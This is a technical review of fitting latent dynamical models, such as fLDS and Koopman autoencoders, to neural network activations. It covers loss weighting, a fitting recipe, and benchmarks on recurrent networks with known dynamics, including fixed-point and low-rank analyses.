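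Exact reconstruction is a realistic concern only in some cases. With fewer latent variables than the activations' intrinsic dimension, a smooth readout must leave errors, and the fitted σ matches the size of those errors. But a sufficiently winding curve can pass through any finite set of points, so even one latent variable could memorise a small training set. Rounding also limits how small σ² can usefully be. Many language models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values between 1 and 2 are spaced 1/128 apart. Rounding alone gives activations in that range an error variance of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so a model with σ² = 10⁻⁶ would be fitting rounding error.

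Perfect reconstruction also doesn't reveal how many latent variables are needed to describe the data. Koehler and colleagues trained VAEs with eight latent variables on points from the surface of an ordinary sphere, which has an intrinsic dimension of two, padded with zeros to 16 coordinates. Training drove the reconstruction error toward zero with five latent variables active, and more than half of the generated points lay inside the sphere instead of on it. When they kept the variance from falling below about 0.018, the number of active variables dropped to three. A floor of about 0.0003 gave much the same results as no floor.

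Koehler and colleagues call the benefit of a floor inconclusive. It gave the correct dimension in all six versions of another dataset, but one dimension too many in all five versions of the sphere. The sphere results seem to count less against the floor than this conclusion suggests, because no continuous encoder can map a whole sphere into a plane without sending two different points to the same place. A model of the sphere therefore needs at least three latent variables. For the same reason, a model of a ring needs two latent variables to represent one angle.

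### Reconstruction outweighs the dynamics

The reconstruction error in the ELBO has a weight of 1/(2σ²), which grows without limit as σ approaches zero, while the penalty for departing from the linear dynamics does not depend on σ. Suppose a latent path fits the dynamics terribly, missing its linear prediction by ten standard deviations in all ten latent variables at every step. This adds 500 per step to the penalty. If the same path reduces the readout's errors tenfold, the reconstruction term improves by more than 9,400.

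The actual penalty is even lower because training also adjusts the process noise Q. Once Q has widened to cover A's prediction errors, they are no longer ten standard deviations in size, and the penalty falls to about 23 per step. Training can therefore finish with an excellent reconstruction and a latent path that A barely predicts. A fitted Q about as large as the variance of the latent state indicates that this has happened.

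Dai and Wipf find the same imbalance in VAEs. The score depends so heavily on σ that fitting the surface slightly better outweighs matching how the data are distributed along it. They therefore train in two stages. The first VAE learns the surface, and a second, much smaller one learns the distribution of the first one's latent states. This reduced a standard distance between generated and real images from 54.5 to 12.6 on handwritten digits and from 60.5 to 44.4 on photographs of faces. Training both stages together did no better than the first stage alone, because training used the extra parameters to reduce reconstruction error too.

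Dai and Wipf's two stages can be adapted by training an autoencoder on the activations first and then fitting linear dynamics to its latent states. This is simple and worth trying, but a single matrix cannot adapt to whatever latent states the first stage produces, as their flexible second-stage network can. If the autoencoder stretches some parts of a ring and squeezes others, a steady rotation becomes uneven, and no fixed 2 × 2 matrix reproduces it. The autoencoder and the dynamics therefore need to train together so that the dynamics influence the choice of latent coordinates, with a weight on the dynamics that does not vanish with σ.

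### The Koopman autoencoder

Such a weight comes out of the ELBO if the process noise shrinks along with the readout noise. Let Q have the same variance q in every direction, and let φ be the encoder, which now returns a single point. Multiply the negative ELBO by 2σ², then let σ² and q go to zero together while their ratio λ = σ²/q stays fixed. The logarithms, the sampling noise and the prior on the first state all disappear, leaving

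loss = Σ_t ‖x(t) − f(φ(x(t)))‖² + λ Σ_t ‖φ(x(t+1)) − A φ(x(t))‖²

The first sum is the loss of an ordinary autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. The second penalises latent states that a fixed matrix predicts poorly. If q stays constant while σ falls, λ goes to zero and the second sum vanishes, which is the imbalance described above.

Engineers arrived at nearly the same loss from a different starting point and call the model a Koopman autoencoder. In 1931 the mathematician Bernard Koopman showed that nonlinear dynamics become linear if you track functions of the state instead of the state itself, although this may take infinitely many functions. Engineers hope that a few well-chosen functions are enough.

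Lusch, Kutz and Brunton (2017), in *Deep learning for universal linear embeddings of nonlinear dynamics*, give an example with two variables. The first, x₁, decays toward zero at a rate of 0.05, and the second, x₂, moves toward x₁² at a rate of 1. The square makes the system nonlinear, but the combination x₂ − 1.11 x₁² decays at a rate of 1, so it and x₁ together follow linear dynamics. Using only simulated paths, their autoencoder found coordinates in which the dynamics were linear, with the correct decay rates.

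Lusch and colleagues' frictionless pendulum is harder to model because a wide swing takes longer than a narrow one, and a fixed matrix has fixed frequencies. They let a second network adjust the matrix's eigenvalues according to the latent state, much as VIND lets A vary. With a fixed A, they would have needed many more latent variables to approximate the changing frequency.

#### Choosing the weights

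Shrinking the latent space lowers the two-term loss without improving the dynamics. If the encoder halves every latent value and the readout doubles it back, the reconstruction is the same but the dynamics penalty falls to a quarter. Repeating this makes the penalty arbitrarily small. The full ELBO does not have this problem, because the rescaling shrinks the posterior and the prior by the same factor and leaves the KL term unchanged.

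Koopman autoencoders usually add a third term that compares the predicted activation with the actual one:

‖x(t+1) − f(A φ(x(t)))‖²

This error is measured in the units of the activations, so shrinking the latent space does not reduce it. Another solution is to rescale the latent variables to unit variance during training, which prevents the latent space from shrinking.

*Deep Koopman Sensing* (2026) gives all three terms a weight of 1. The effect of these weights depends on whether the program sums or averages the squared errors, so reusing a published weight requires using the same convention. With 4,096 units and ten latent variables, switching from sums to averages makes the latent term about 410 times heavier relative to reconstruction. In the probabilistic model, equal weights on averages correspond to σ²/q ≈ 410, meaning each unit's leftover variance is about 410 times the process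 noise variance.

*Learning the Koopman Operator using Attention Free Transformers* (2026) adds a fourth term, a penalty that pushes A toward a matrix that rotates the state without stretching or shrinking it. The penalty stops long predictions from growing without bound or decaying to zero. It would be a poor choice for measuring how quickly a network forgets, because it favours a latent state that never decays. Moore, Mann and Chen (2024), in *Automated Global Analysis of Experimental Dynamics through Low-Dimensional Linear Embeddings*, penalise only growth, so the rate of decay can still be learned from the data.

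*Multifactor Sequential Disentanglement via Structured Koopman Autoencoders* (2023) solves for the best A on each batch of sequences, both during and after training, instead of learning a single fixed matrix. This suits its purpose of separating factors within a sequence, but a claim that one linear rule governs a network on all prompts requires the same A for all of them.

#### How far ahead to predict

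A small error in A is hard to see one step ahead. If the true multiplier is 0.99 and the fitted one is 0.97, the first prediction is off by 2%. After 50 steps, the true value has fallen from 1 to 0.61 and the prediction to 0.22. Many Koopman autoencoders are therefore trained by applying A repeatedly and comparing every prediction with the data. *Tracking and forecasting oscillatory data streams using Koopman autoencoders and Kalman filtering* (2024) averages the errors over all horizons up to a limit. *Bilevel optimization for data-driven learning of Koopman embeddings using kernel-based autoencoders* (2026) reports that earlier work with neural networks found such training more accurate and more robust.

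Moore and colleagues give distant predictions less weight and change the effective horizon during training by varying that weight. Compared with a fixed horizon, this improved their long-range predictions by nearly two orders of magnitude. But their systems were mostly pendulums, circuits and other devices that run without external input. A language model receives a new token at every step. If the dynamical model left out those tokens, training with a long horizon would make A shrink every prediction toward the average.

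Encouragingly, the same experiments needed fewer latent variables than earlier linear embeddings. Moore and colleagues needed three for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear circuit with two variables, where earlier embeddings had used between 20 and 100. They needed six for the Duffing oscillator, which has two variables and two resting points, where earlier embeddings had used between 21 and 1,000. Both models still needed more than two latent variables because their latent dynamics had to be linear. For a chaotic double pendulum, adding latent variables made little difference to the prediction error.

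Linear dynamics cannot select between two resting points, but a model with linear latent dynamics can still fit a system that has them if its encoder identifies which one the system will reach. In the model of a magnetic pendulum with several resting positions, one latent direction stayed constant over time and marked the region from which the pendulum would settle at a given position. The encoder had already computed the destination, so the linear dynamics only had to preserve it. Similarly, a Koopman autoencoder fitted to a decision-making network could have simple dynamics because its encoder computes the decision. Many other sets of coordinates could also make the same dynamics linear.

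### What a probabilistic model still offers

If the posterior is practically a point, sampling from it during training may be unnecessary. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *FPGA Deployment of LFADS for Real-time Neuroscience Experiments*, removed the sampling step from a simplified LFADS so that the model would fit on a programmable chip. They found "almost no impact on the model performance" on data from 170 trials of a monkey reaching, recorded on 70 channels.

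This is weak evidence for the present case, though it points in the expected direction. The simplified LFADS drew only one random vector per trial, its starting state, whereas fLDS has noise at every step. The training loss was still a Poisson likelihood, so the simplification removed uncertainty about the latent state but kept the observation noise. The two scores measured how well the model predicted spikes and how well its factors tracked the hand, so they would not show whether the latent path had changed or whether the model had lost a useful estimate of its own uncertainty. But spikes leave far more uncertainty about the latent state than activations do, so if sampling made little difference with spikes, it should matter even less with activations.

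The noise terms remain useful for other reasons, the first being that they describe the residual x − f(z). For activations, this residual is everything the network computed that the latent state leaves out, such as the identity of the current word or the syntax of the sentence. For spikes, by contrast, part of the gap between the expected rate and the count is randomness that no model could predict. If the errors in the activations were independent and equally large across units, each principal component of the residuals would hold about 0.02% of their variance in a 4,096-unit network, so a component with 5% is a variable that the model missed. Correlation between successive residuals is a sign that the missing variable also persists over time.

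Real uncertainty enters through the inputs. Repeating a prompt repeats the activations, but a model generating its own text usually samples each token at random, so the next token is unknown when forecasting the next activation. Process noise can represent this uncertainty only crudely. Suppose two equally likely tokens would move a latent variable to 1 and −1 respectively. The best Gaussian forecast has mean 0 and variance 1, so its most probable value, 0, never occurs. Supplying the token as an input u(t) removes this part of the uncertainty, and the remaining process noise then measures how far the dynamics depart from linearity.

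A researcher can also add the noise after deterministic training. This involves estimating Q from the errors of the linear predictions and σ² from the reconstruction errors, then running a Kalman filter on the latent states. *Tracking and forecasting oscillatory data streams* takes a similar approach, combining a Koopman autoencoder with a Kalman filter.

With a probabilistic model, we can compare all the candidates by log-likelihood, even when they have different numbers of latent variables, but this score can be misleading for activations. In a 4,096-unit network, reducing the typical error by 1% raises the log-likelihood by about 41 per token. That gain looks decisive, but it is this large because the score counts correlated errors as independent. Multiplying all the activations by ten lowers the score by 9,431 per token without changing the fit. It is safer to compare models only on identically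 scaled activations, to report the share of variance explained alongside the likelihood, and to judge whether a difference is reliable by how much it varies between prompts.

### What full recording changes

*BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato et al., 2026) describes each brain recording as a partial and noisy view of the system behind it. Its dataset is among the largest of its kind, with 688 probe insertions in 139 mice and more than 600,000 recorded units before quality checks. Even so, each insertion recorded fewer than a thousand units on average, from a brain with tens of millions of neurons.

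Leaving units out of a recording adds noise and can also make a deterministic system look random. Suppose the joint state of two units rotates by a quarter turn per step and a researcher records only the first unit, which reads 1, 0, −1, 0 and then repeats. A reading of 0 is followed by −1 half the time and by 1 the other half, but the readings of both units together determine the next state. Moore and colleagues deal with partial measurements by feeding the encoder several past readings as well as the current one. This is unnecessary when the full state of a simple recurrent network is recorded.

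Full recording also changes the purpose of the latent model. Versteeg and colleagues note that researchers can examine an artificial network's dynamics directly but must estimate a brain's dynamics from its activity. A network's weights give its exact update rule, so a latent model of the network summarizes known dynamics. Researchers can therefore check the model's predictions against the network itself, including predictions that start from states absent from the data.

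However, recording one layer in full captures only part of a transformer's state. A latent model fit along the text without the stored keys and values is therefore based on incomplete observations, as in neuroscience when only some neurons are recorded, though the problem is milder here.

The researcher also has to choose the prompts. A latent variable can appear in the fit only if it varies in the data, so prompts in one language will not reveal a variable that tracks language. A narrow set of prompts can also make activations look lower-dimensional than they are. Exact data do not determine how many latent variables to use. In brain recordings, noise hides the weaker dimensions and roughly limits how many latent variables a researcher can justify. Exact activations have no such limit, and each extra latent variable usually improves the reconstruction a little.

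### A fitting recipe

There seems to be no published fit of fLDS to a transformer with settings to copy. The procedure below combines the results above with settings that worked on neural recordings. Its numbers are starting points.

1. Split the data by prompt before computing anything else, and calculate means, scales and principal components from the training prompts only. *BrainWideBench* tests on 13 mice that were absent from pretraining. The equivalent here is to hold out whole documents, plus at least one kind of text that the training set does not contain.

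2. Subtract each unit's mean, then divide all the units by one common number so that their average variance is 1. Since σ is the same for every unit, a unit with 100 times the variance of another can have 100 times the influence on the fit. Scaling each unit separately would even this out, and it is reasonable for the hidden units of a recurrent network. In the residual stream, single entries have no special status, so separate scaling distorts the geometry for no clear benefit.

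3. Fit the simple competitors first. One predicts that the next activation will equal the current one, which is hard to beat when activations change slowly. The other is a linear dynamical system, fitted with the same number of latent variables as the nonlinear model and then with more.

4. Make the readout wide enough. Gao and colleagues used two hidden layers of 60 units, and Versteeg and colleagues used two of 150. The last step of such a readout is linear, so with 60 hidden units its output can never leave a 60-dimensional flat space, however many latent variables feed into it. If 95% of the variance takes 300 principal components, a 60-unit readout must miss more than 5%. The last hidden layer should therefore have more units than the activations' linear dimension at the chosen threshold. For 4,096 activations and ten latent variables, two layers of 60 already take about 254,000 parameters,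 against 45,000 for a linear readout.

5. Fix σ², or put a floor under it, and do not let it depend on the latent state. A sensible value is the held-out error of an autoencoder with the same number of latent variables and no dynamics. Repeat the fit with σ² ten times larger and ten times smaller. If the latent path changes a great deal, the result depends on the weighting as much as on the network.

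6. Include the error of the decoded prediction in the loss, and keep the latent variables at unit variance. Start with predictions one step ahead and lengthen the horizon gradually to about eight steps, the longest that *Deep Koopman Sensing* tried. Along the text, supply the tokens as inputs before going further than one step.

7. Choose the number of latent variables by prediction error on validation prompts that play no part in the final test. Moore and colleagues took the smallest number that did not make predictions noticeably worse, and they suspected that some of the extra motions in larger models were false. The reconstruction error is a bad guide, because it keeps falling as latent variables are added.

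A deterministic Koopman autoencoder is the easier model to start with, since it needs no sampling and its weights are explicit. The Gaussian fLDS is worth the extra work when some inputs are unknown or when the goal is to determine how far to trust a forecast. For either model, the first check after training should measure how much better A predicts the next latent state than assuming the state stays the same. If the improvement is negligible, the model has learned little about the dynamics, and the eigenvalues of A are not worth interpreting.

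## Trials on recurrent networks whose dynamics are known

A latent model can infer the wrong state and still predict its own next state well. Researchers can detect this error only when they know the true state, so they test models on systems whose equations or weights they have. Neuroscientists ran most of the trials on recurrent networks, and they converted the known activity into simulated spikes before fitting the models, so their results are a better guide to brain recordings than to exact activations.

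### Scoring a recovered latent state

The rate R² is the share of the variance in the true firing rates that the model's rates explain. For an artificial network, activations would replace firing rates. A model can reach a perfect rate R² and still contain extra latent variables that never affect the rates.

In *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, Sedler, Versteeg and Pandarinath (2022) introduced the state R² to detect latent variables that a model invents. This score is the fraction of variance in the inferred latent state that a linear regression on the true state explains. Invented variables lower it because the true state does not predict them. A regression that predicts the true state from the inferred one detects variables that the model missed.

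Suppose the true state has two independent variables, a and b, each spread evenly over the same range around zero.

| Inferred latent variables | True state predicts inferred (state R²) | Inferred state predicts true |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 1 |
| a only | 1 | 0.5 |
| a, b and an unrelated variable of equal variance | 0.67 | 1 |
| a, b and the unrelated variable at a tenth of the size | 0.995 | 1 |
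| a³ and b³ | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A model that recovers only half the state gets a perfect state R², so the score is useful only alongside a measure of reconstruction. The score also depends on scale, so shrinking the unrelated variable almost removes its effect on the score, even though the dynamics could amplify that variable again at a later step. The cubing matters most for models like fLDS. A flexible readout can undo it, but both scores still fall to 0.84.

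Fixed points test the dynamics more directly. A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. Take a single unit that follows

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t))

The unit has fixed points at 0, 0.957 and −0.957. The slope of the rule at 0 is 2, so small deviations double at each step. At the other two points the slope is about 0.17, so small deviations shrink to about a sixth of their size at each step. The unit can therefore store one bit. In a larger network, the slope is replaced by a matrix, the Jacobian, whose eigenvalues determine how small deviations grow or shrink. A fitted model with the right dynamics should have corresponding fixed points with similar eigenvalues.

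### Recurrent and neural-ODE generators

Sedler and colleagues simulated spikes from chaotic systems defined by equations rather than from trained networks. Their main example was the three-variable Arneodo system. They mapped its state linearly to log firing rates, drew Poisson spikes from those rates, and trained models on 1,280 segments of 70 time steps each.

They compared two generators, the part of the model that produces the latent path. One was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network in which every hidden unit is also a latent variable, so making it more powerful adds latent variables. The other was a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), in which a separate network computes the change in the latent state, so three latent variables can have complicated dynamics. Both had a linear readout to the log rates.

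The GRU needed ten latent variables to reconstruct the activity as well as the neural ODE did with three. The three-variable neural ODE had a state R² of 0.94. The GRU's highest was 0.69, with 50 variables, so 31% of the variance in its latent state had no linear counterpart in the real system. A harmless nonlinear distortion of the latent space could explain part of that, but the fixed points of the larger GRUs had many extra attracting directions, which suggests a real error. These directions let the latent path start far from the region that the data occupied and fall toward it.

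Sedler and colleagues removed the neural ODE's components one at a time to find out why it did better. Removing the hidden layer hurt performance about as much as making the network predict the next state directly instead of the change in state. Using continuous rather than discrete time made little difference.

Held-out likelihood also did not always identify the right number of latent variables. On spikes from the Lorenz system, which also has three variables, neural ODEs with five or ten latent variables scored clearly better than the one with three. Every model also missed a fixed point of a third chaotic system, the Rössler system, that lay far from the simulated paths, where there were no data to fit.

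These experiments are four years old, and few people would choose a plain GRU as the generator today. But the weakness the experiments exposed also applies to fLDS. Its dynamics are a single matrix, so the only way to make them richer is to add latent variables.

### Readouts that hide nothing

The true readout in that comparison was log-linear, so a nonlinear readout offered no advantage. In their 2023 work on ODIN, Versteeg and colleagues kept the Arneodo system but passed the signal for each of 12 simulated neurons through its own S-shaped curve, ranging from almost straight to almost a step. The models were again given only spikes. They all had neural-ODE dynamics but differed in their readouts.

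ODIN's readout pads the latent state with zeros until it has one entry per neuron, so three latent variables and 12 neurons require nine zeros. A small network then adds 20 small changes to this vector, one after another. Subtracting the changes in reverse order approximately recovers the latent state. Because each change is small, different latent states are unlikely to produce the same firing rates.

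With three latent variables, state R² was 0.70 with the linear readout, 0.89 with an ordinary neural-network readout and 0.93 with ODIN. Making the readout nonlinear gave a large improvement. The gap of 0.04 between the two nonlinear readouts is not convincing by itself, since cubing the latent variables lowers state R² by four times as much. But the gap widened quickly when the models had more latent variables than the real system, because the ordinary network's state R² fell while ODIN's stayed high. This result is more useful, since in practice nobody knows the true number of latent variables.

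The fixed points agree with the scores. With three latent variables, the linear model placed all three fixed points roughly correctly but missed the rotation around the central one. ODIN and the ordinary network both captured the rotation.

Versteeg and colleagues also looked for the cause of the invented activity. They fitted linear-readout models with ten latent variables to spikes from a log-linear version of the system. The readout had an average effective rank of 3.74, so about six of the ten variables had no effect on the predicted rates. Yet these models reconstructed the activity better than models with three variables. The variables that didn't affect the rates apparently helped the generator control the ones that did. A second kind of invertible readout worked about as well as ODIN's, which suggests that the benefit comes from the one-to-one mapping rather than ODIN's particular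 design.

On real recordings from a monkey's motor cortex, only reconstruction could be scored. ODIN with 10 latent variables predicted held-out neurons better than the linear readout did with 25 (0.333 against 0.287 bits per spike). A version of LFADS with 100 latent variables did better than both, but in the simulations, high-dimensional models most often produced activity that was not in the simulated system.

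These experiments don't test linear dynamics combined with a nonlinear readout, because the Arneodo system is chaotic and every model had nonlinear dynamics. They also leave out contrastively trained encoders such as CEBRA, which learns to place related time points close together. Versteeg and colleagues excluded these encoders because they have no explicit dynamics to examine. Researchers could still compute a state R² for CEBRA's latent state, but to compare fixed points they would have to fit a separate dynamical model to its output.

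### Networks trained to perform tasks

Chaotic systems are convenient to simulate, but they do not compute anything and usually receive no input. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, therefore trained recurrent networks on three tasks and used the networks' hidden units to simulate spiking neurons. The journal version, *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, appeared in October 2026 with two more tasks. It describes chaotic systems as a useful complement, whereas the preprint called them poor proxies for neural circuits.

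| Task | What the trained network does | Notable dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Three-bit flip-flop | remembers the sign of the last pulse on each of three channels | stable fixed points at the eight corners of a cube |
| MultiTask | performs 15 short cognitive tasks | in one task, a ring of fixed points that stores an angle |
| RandomTarget | moves a simulated arm with six muscles | inputs that depend on the network's own commands |
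| PhaseCodedMemory | remembers a stimulus in the timing of an oscillation | rotating paths |
| ChaoticDelayedMatching | compares two cues separated by a delay | close to chaotic |

The project does not rank the models overall, because a single score would encourage people to optimise for it, but its comparisons are still informative. With the true inputs supplied, a linear dynamical system failed on the flip-flop, while LFADS and a GRU recovered the cube. On a MultiTask memory problem, the linear model began to produce its answer before the response period. All three models looked good on RandomTarget, but the inputs included muscle lengths, vision and the target, so those inputs could have supplied much of the structure.

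#### Could a nonlinear readout rescue the linear model?

fLDS is not among the toolkit's baselines, but a small calculation shows what its readout could do for the flip-flop. Let one latent variable follow

z(t+1) = 0.4 z(t) + u(t)

where u is 1, −1 or 0. A pulse that has just arrived contributes 1, and all earlier pulses together contribute at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …, which is 0.67. The latest pulse always wins, and empty steps shrink everything equally. The sign of z is therefore always the sign of the last pulse, and a steep enough readout could report it.

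Linear dynamics with a nonlinear readout can solve the flip-flop in principle, but the solution is useless in practice because the signal fades. After ten steps without a pulse, the latest pulse contributes about 0.0001. The toolkit's input channels are noisy, and the noise would overwrite the memory long before then. A network with real fixed points corrects small errors instead.

The toolkit's simulated neurons have log firing rates that are linear in the trained network's hidden state, so any curvature comes from the network. This makes the toolkit well suited to testing for nonlinear structure in AI activations. It also includes the trained networks, so a researcher could skip the spikes and fit fLDS directly to the hidden activations.

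#### Similar paths, different mechanisms

To study model size, the toolkit's developers fitted 35 neural ODEs with between 2 and 64 latent variables to spikes from the flip-flop network. Two variables were too few to reconstruct the activity. As the number of variables grew, reconstruction levelled off and the state R² declined. They also estimated how fast nearby latent paths separate, and models with 8 to 16 variables matched the real network most closely.

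PhaseCodedMemory shows that a model can have a high state R² and still misrepresent how a network encodes its stimuli. As LFADS models grew, the rate R² rose from 0.68 to 0.77 and the state R² fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The real network traces overlapping rings for its two stimuli and distinguishes them by timing. The LFADS latent states separated the two stimuli in space, which would suggest that the network distinguishes them by its average activity. Choosing the model with the best reconstruction would have led to the wrong conclusion about the code, even though its state R² was above 0.9.

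Another failure occurred when LFADS had to infer the flip-flop's inputs. Some models produced latent paths almost identical to the real ones but had no fixed points at the corners of the cube, so they relied on their inferred inputs to maintain the memory. Supplying an artificial network's recorded inputs avoids this error.

A Princeton senior thesis, *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making* (2025), extended the comparison to a decision-making task and found that fitted models could match the data without preserving the original networks' timescales. The abstract gives no cause, but errors in the fitted dynamics too small to notice in one-step predictions could produce this result. The thesis also found the state R² reliable only for low-dimensional models.

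#### Comparing the rules themselves

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), introduced in *Beyond Geometry*, compares two systems by their dynamics instead of the shapes of their paths. In the toolkit's version, the program expands each system's activity into a longer vector, for example by appending earlier time steps. It then fits one large matrix that advances this vector by a step, which is close to the Koopman approach. If the two matrices are A and B, the distance is the smallest value of

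‖A − C B C⁻¹‖

over all rotations and reflections C, where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. Two systems that both turn by 10 degrees per step have a distance of zero, whichever planes they turn in. If one turns by 10 degrees and the other by 30, the distance is 0.49.

*Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) tested DSA on simulated attractors and recurrent networks. DSA was more robust to noise than Procrustes analysis and CKA, two common measures of geometric similarity. The toolkit's developers recommend comparing DSA distances with one another, since a single distance is hard to interpret.

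### Starting from the weights

With full access to a recurrent network, a researcher can find its fixed points without fitting a latent model. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, set out the standard method. Write the network's update as F(h, u), where h is the hidden activation and u the input. Hold the input constant, start from a hidden activation the network has actually visited, and adjust h to minimise

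‖h − F(h, u)‖²

Repeating this from many starting points gives fixed points, along with slow points, where the state barely moves. The Jacobian at each one gives a local linear model. The published version, *Opening the black box* (2013), applies the method to networks including a three-bit flip-flop, a sine-wave generator controlled by its input and a network that averages its last two inputs. In each case, the fixed points, slow points and local linear models were enough to infer how the network worked.

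#### Networks that read reviews

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained four kinds of recurrent network on three datasets to classify reviews as positive or negative. In their main example, an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three principal components accounted for about 90% of the variance in the hidden activations. The search found about 500 approximate fixed points, spread along a line. Positive words pushed the state toward one end of the line and negative words toward the other, while neutral words hardly moved it.

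The local linear models explain how the network keeps count. A word x that arrives k steps before the end of a review changes the final state by a sum of terms of the form

λᵏ r (ℓ · Jx)

with one term for each eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian. Here J is the matrix that converts a word into a push on the state, the left eigenvector ℓ determines how much of that push counts, and the right eigenvector r is the direction in which the network stores it. For the slowest mode, r pointed along the line of fixed points. Its time constant, the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value, was about 1,000 words. The next two modes had time constants of about 100 words, while an average Yelp review has about 175. Over an average review, the slowest mode keeps 84% of what it stored and a mode with a time constant of 100 keeps 17%.

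The network therefore mostly adds up positive and negative words. A simple classifier that ignores word order reached 93.4% accuracy on Yelp, against 95.1% for the LSTM, and on a set of film reviews it beat all four networks. Linear methods miss very little in a network like this. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a nonlinear method to give each fixed point a position along the line, and the result closely matched the result from PCA.

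Sorting text into more categories can add dimensions without adding curvature. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the attractors of networks that sort text into N classes form an (N−1)-dimensional simplex, which is a line for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. A simplex is flat, so its intrinsic and linear dimensions are the same.

A linear model with additive inputs cannot capture how words modify each other, because it gives each word a fixed effect and "not" cannot change the effect of a "good" that follows it. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied a GRU trained on an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the next four. The line of slow points remained, and the Jacobians also had faster modes associated with the two modifiers.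 The modifiers' effect is a nonlinearity in the dynamics, which a flexible readout alone would not reproduce.

#### Where linearisation breaks down

The local linear models predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of about 10%, but over many steps the errors accumulated and the predicted path diverged from the LSTM's. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original, although a linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM. The Jacobian at a fixed point therefore did not give the best linear model for the task. It is accurate for tiny deviations from that point, whereas a trained model can be less accurate there but fit better over the whole region that the network visits.

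The method can also miss some fixed points, and it does not determine which fixed point to use for a given state. Researchers usually pick the nearest.

### Jacobian switching models

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, addressed these problems by training a network together with its own linear approximation. A second network, the expansion network, takes the current approximate state a and returns a nearby point e, which training pushes toward a fixed point of the original network. The next state is then

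a(t+1) = e + J(e) (a(t) − e) + K(e) u(t+1)

where J and K are the original network's Jacobians with respect to its state and its input. At each step the model is linear, but it can move to a different e at the next one. An ordinary switching linear dynamical system (SLDS) has a fixed list of linear regimes, each with its own matrices. Here every matrix comes from the same network weights, so the number of regimes can grow without adding parameters.

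The training loss penalizes both points e that are not fixed points and differences between the approximate state and the network's real hidden state. The approximation is therefore fitted to exact activations, without simulated spikes.

Smith and colleagues ran the approximation through whole 25-step trials of the three-bit flip-flop task, using a GRU of 100 units. It had much less error than the standard linearisation, even though the standard method received the true previous state at every step. The approximation also closely tracked a second network that had to add up one of two noisy signals depending on context.

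But joint training can change the network. An ordinary GRU solves the flip-flop task with stable fixed points at the corners of the cube and saddles between them, which attract the state in some directions and repel it in others. After joint training, the fixed points at the corners were only marginally stable, with some eigenvalues very close to 1. The same change occurred when joint training started from an ordinary trained GRU. This is a serious drawback for a researcher who wants to know how an existing model works, because the better approximation describes a different network. On the context task, the fixed points stayed much the same after joint training.

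#### How little nonlinearity a memory needs

The marginally stable solution suggests how close to linear a memory can be. Consider a one-bit memory that follows

z(t+1) = z(t) + 2u(t), limited to the range from −1 to 1

Without a pulse, z keeps its value. A positive pulse takes it from −1 to 1, and a negative pulse takes it back to −1. The limit on z is the only nonlinearity, and it acts only when a pulse repeats the bit already stored. Without the limit, two positive pulses would take z from −1 to 3, and the next negative pulse would leave it at 1, with the wrong sign.

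If a researcher supplied only the pulses that change the bit, the memory would be exactly linear, with a multiplier of 1. Similarly, in the network of Smith and colleagues, the slow modes at each corner respond almost exclusively to inputs that would flip a stored bit. An fLDS model could fit such a memory well by treating each flip as an external disturbance, either through an input term or through process noise. It would describe the storage correctly but leave out the part of the network that selects which pulses change the bit.

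This near-linearity leaves small errors uncorrected. With a multiplier of 1, z stays displaced after noise pushes it away from its corner, whereas the tanh unit pulls its state back.

#### A nonlinear model that chose linear dynamics

Smith and colleagues also put their switching model inside LFADS and fitted it to spikes recorded from 202 neurons in a monkey's motor cortex during 2,296 reaches. The model allowed different linear dynamics at every time step, but the fitted eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every step of every trial, so one linear system described all the reaches. This supports fLDS's assumption of linear dynamics for reaching, and it may help explain why the linear dynamics of Gao and colleagues predicted reaching activity so well. The flip-flop result shows that the assumption does not hold for every task.

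### Low-rank networks

In a low-rank recurrent network the true latent state is known by design. Suppose the weight from unit j to unit i is the product mᵢnⱼ. Without input, the weighted sum that reaches unit i is then mᵢ times a number κ that all the units share, and this number follows

κ(t+1) = Σⱼ nⱼ tanh(mⱼ κ(t))

The network has one latent variable, however many units it contains. For 100 units, with every m equal to 1 and every n equal to 0.02, the rule becomes κ(t+1) = 2 tanh(κ(t)). Each unit's activation follows the same rule as the tanh unit that stored one bit. A network whose weight matrix is built from two such products has two latent variables, as in the ring network of Schmutz and colleagues.

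If the m's differ between units, the activations tanh(mᵢκ) bend at different rates and trace a curve, although the units' summed inputs stay on a straight line. This makes low-rank networks a good test for fLDS. The researcher knows the number of latent variables and the shape of the readout, and can make the readout more curved by spreading out the m's. The dynamics of κ are usually nonlinear, so the same test shows what a single matrix A fails to capture. Another advantage, according to the toolkit's developers, is that the update rule of a low-rank network can be compared with a fitted one at every latent state, not only along the paths in the data.

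Researchers can also train a low-rank network to reproduce the activity of an ordinary network. The fitted weights then predict the effect of silencing particular units, which researchers can test by silencing the same units in the original network. fLDS cannot make such predictions because its readout runs only from the latent state to the units.

### When a fitted latent model adds something

For a small recurrent network with steady inputs, using the weights to search for fixed points is a better start than fitting a latent model to the activations. The search can find unstable states that the network only passes near, and it does not depend on a choice of readout or number of latent variables. If it finds a line or a flat simplex, as it did for the text classifiers, fitting fLDS would probably take more work and reveal less about the dynamics.

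A fitted model is more attractive when the network has many fixed points or when they form a curve. MultiTask's memory ring, for example, has a different Jacobian at every angle, and a list of several hundred matrices explains little. A latent model could describe them all with two variables that trace a circle. It could also be easier to run forward for many steps, because researchers can train it on long predictions, whereas linearisation errors build up.

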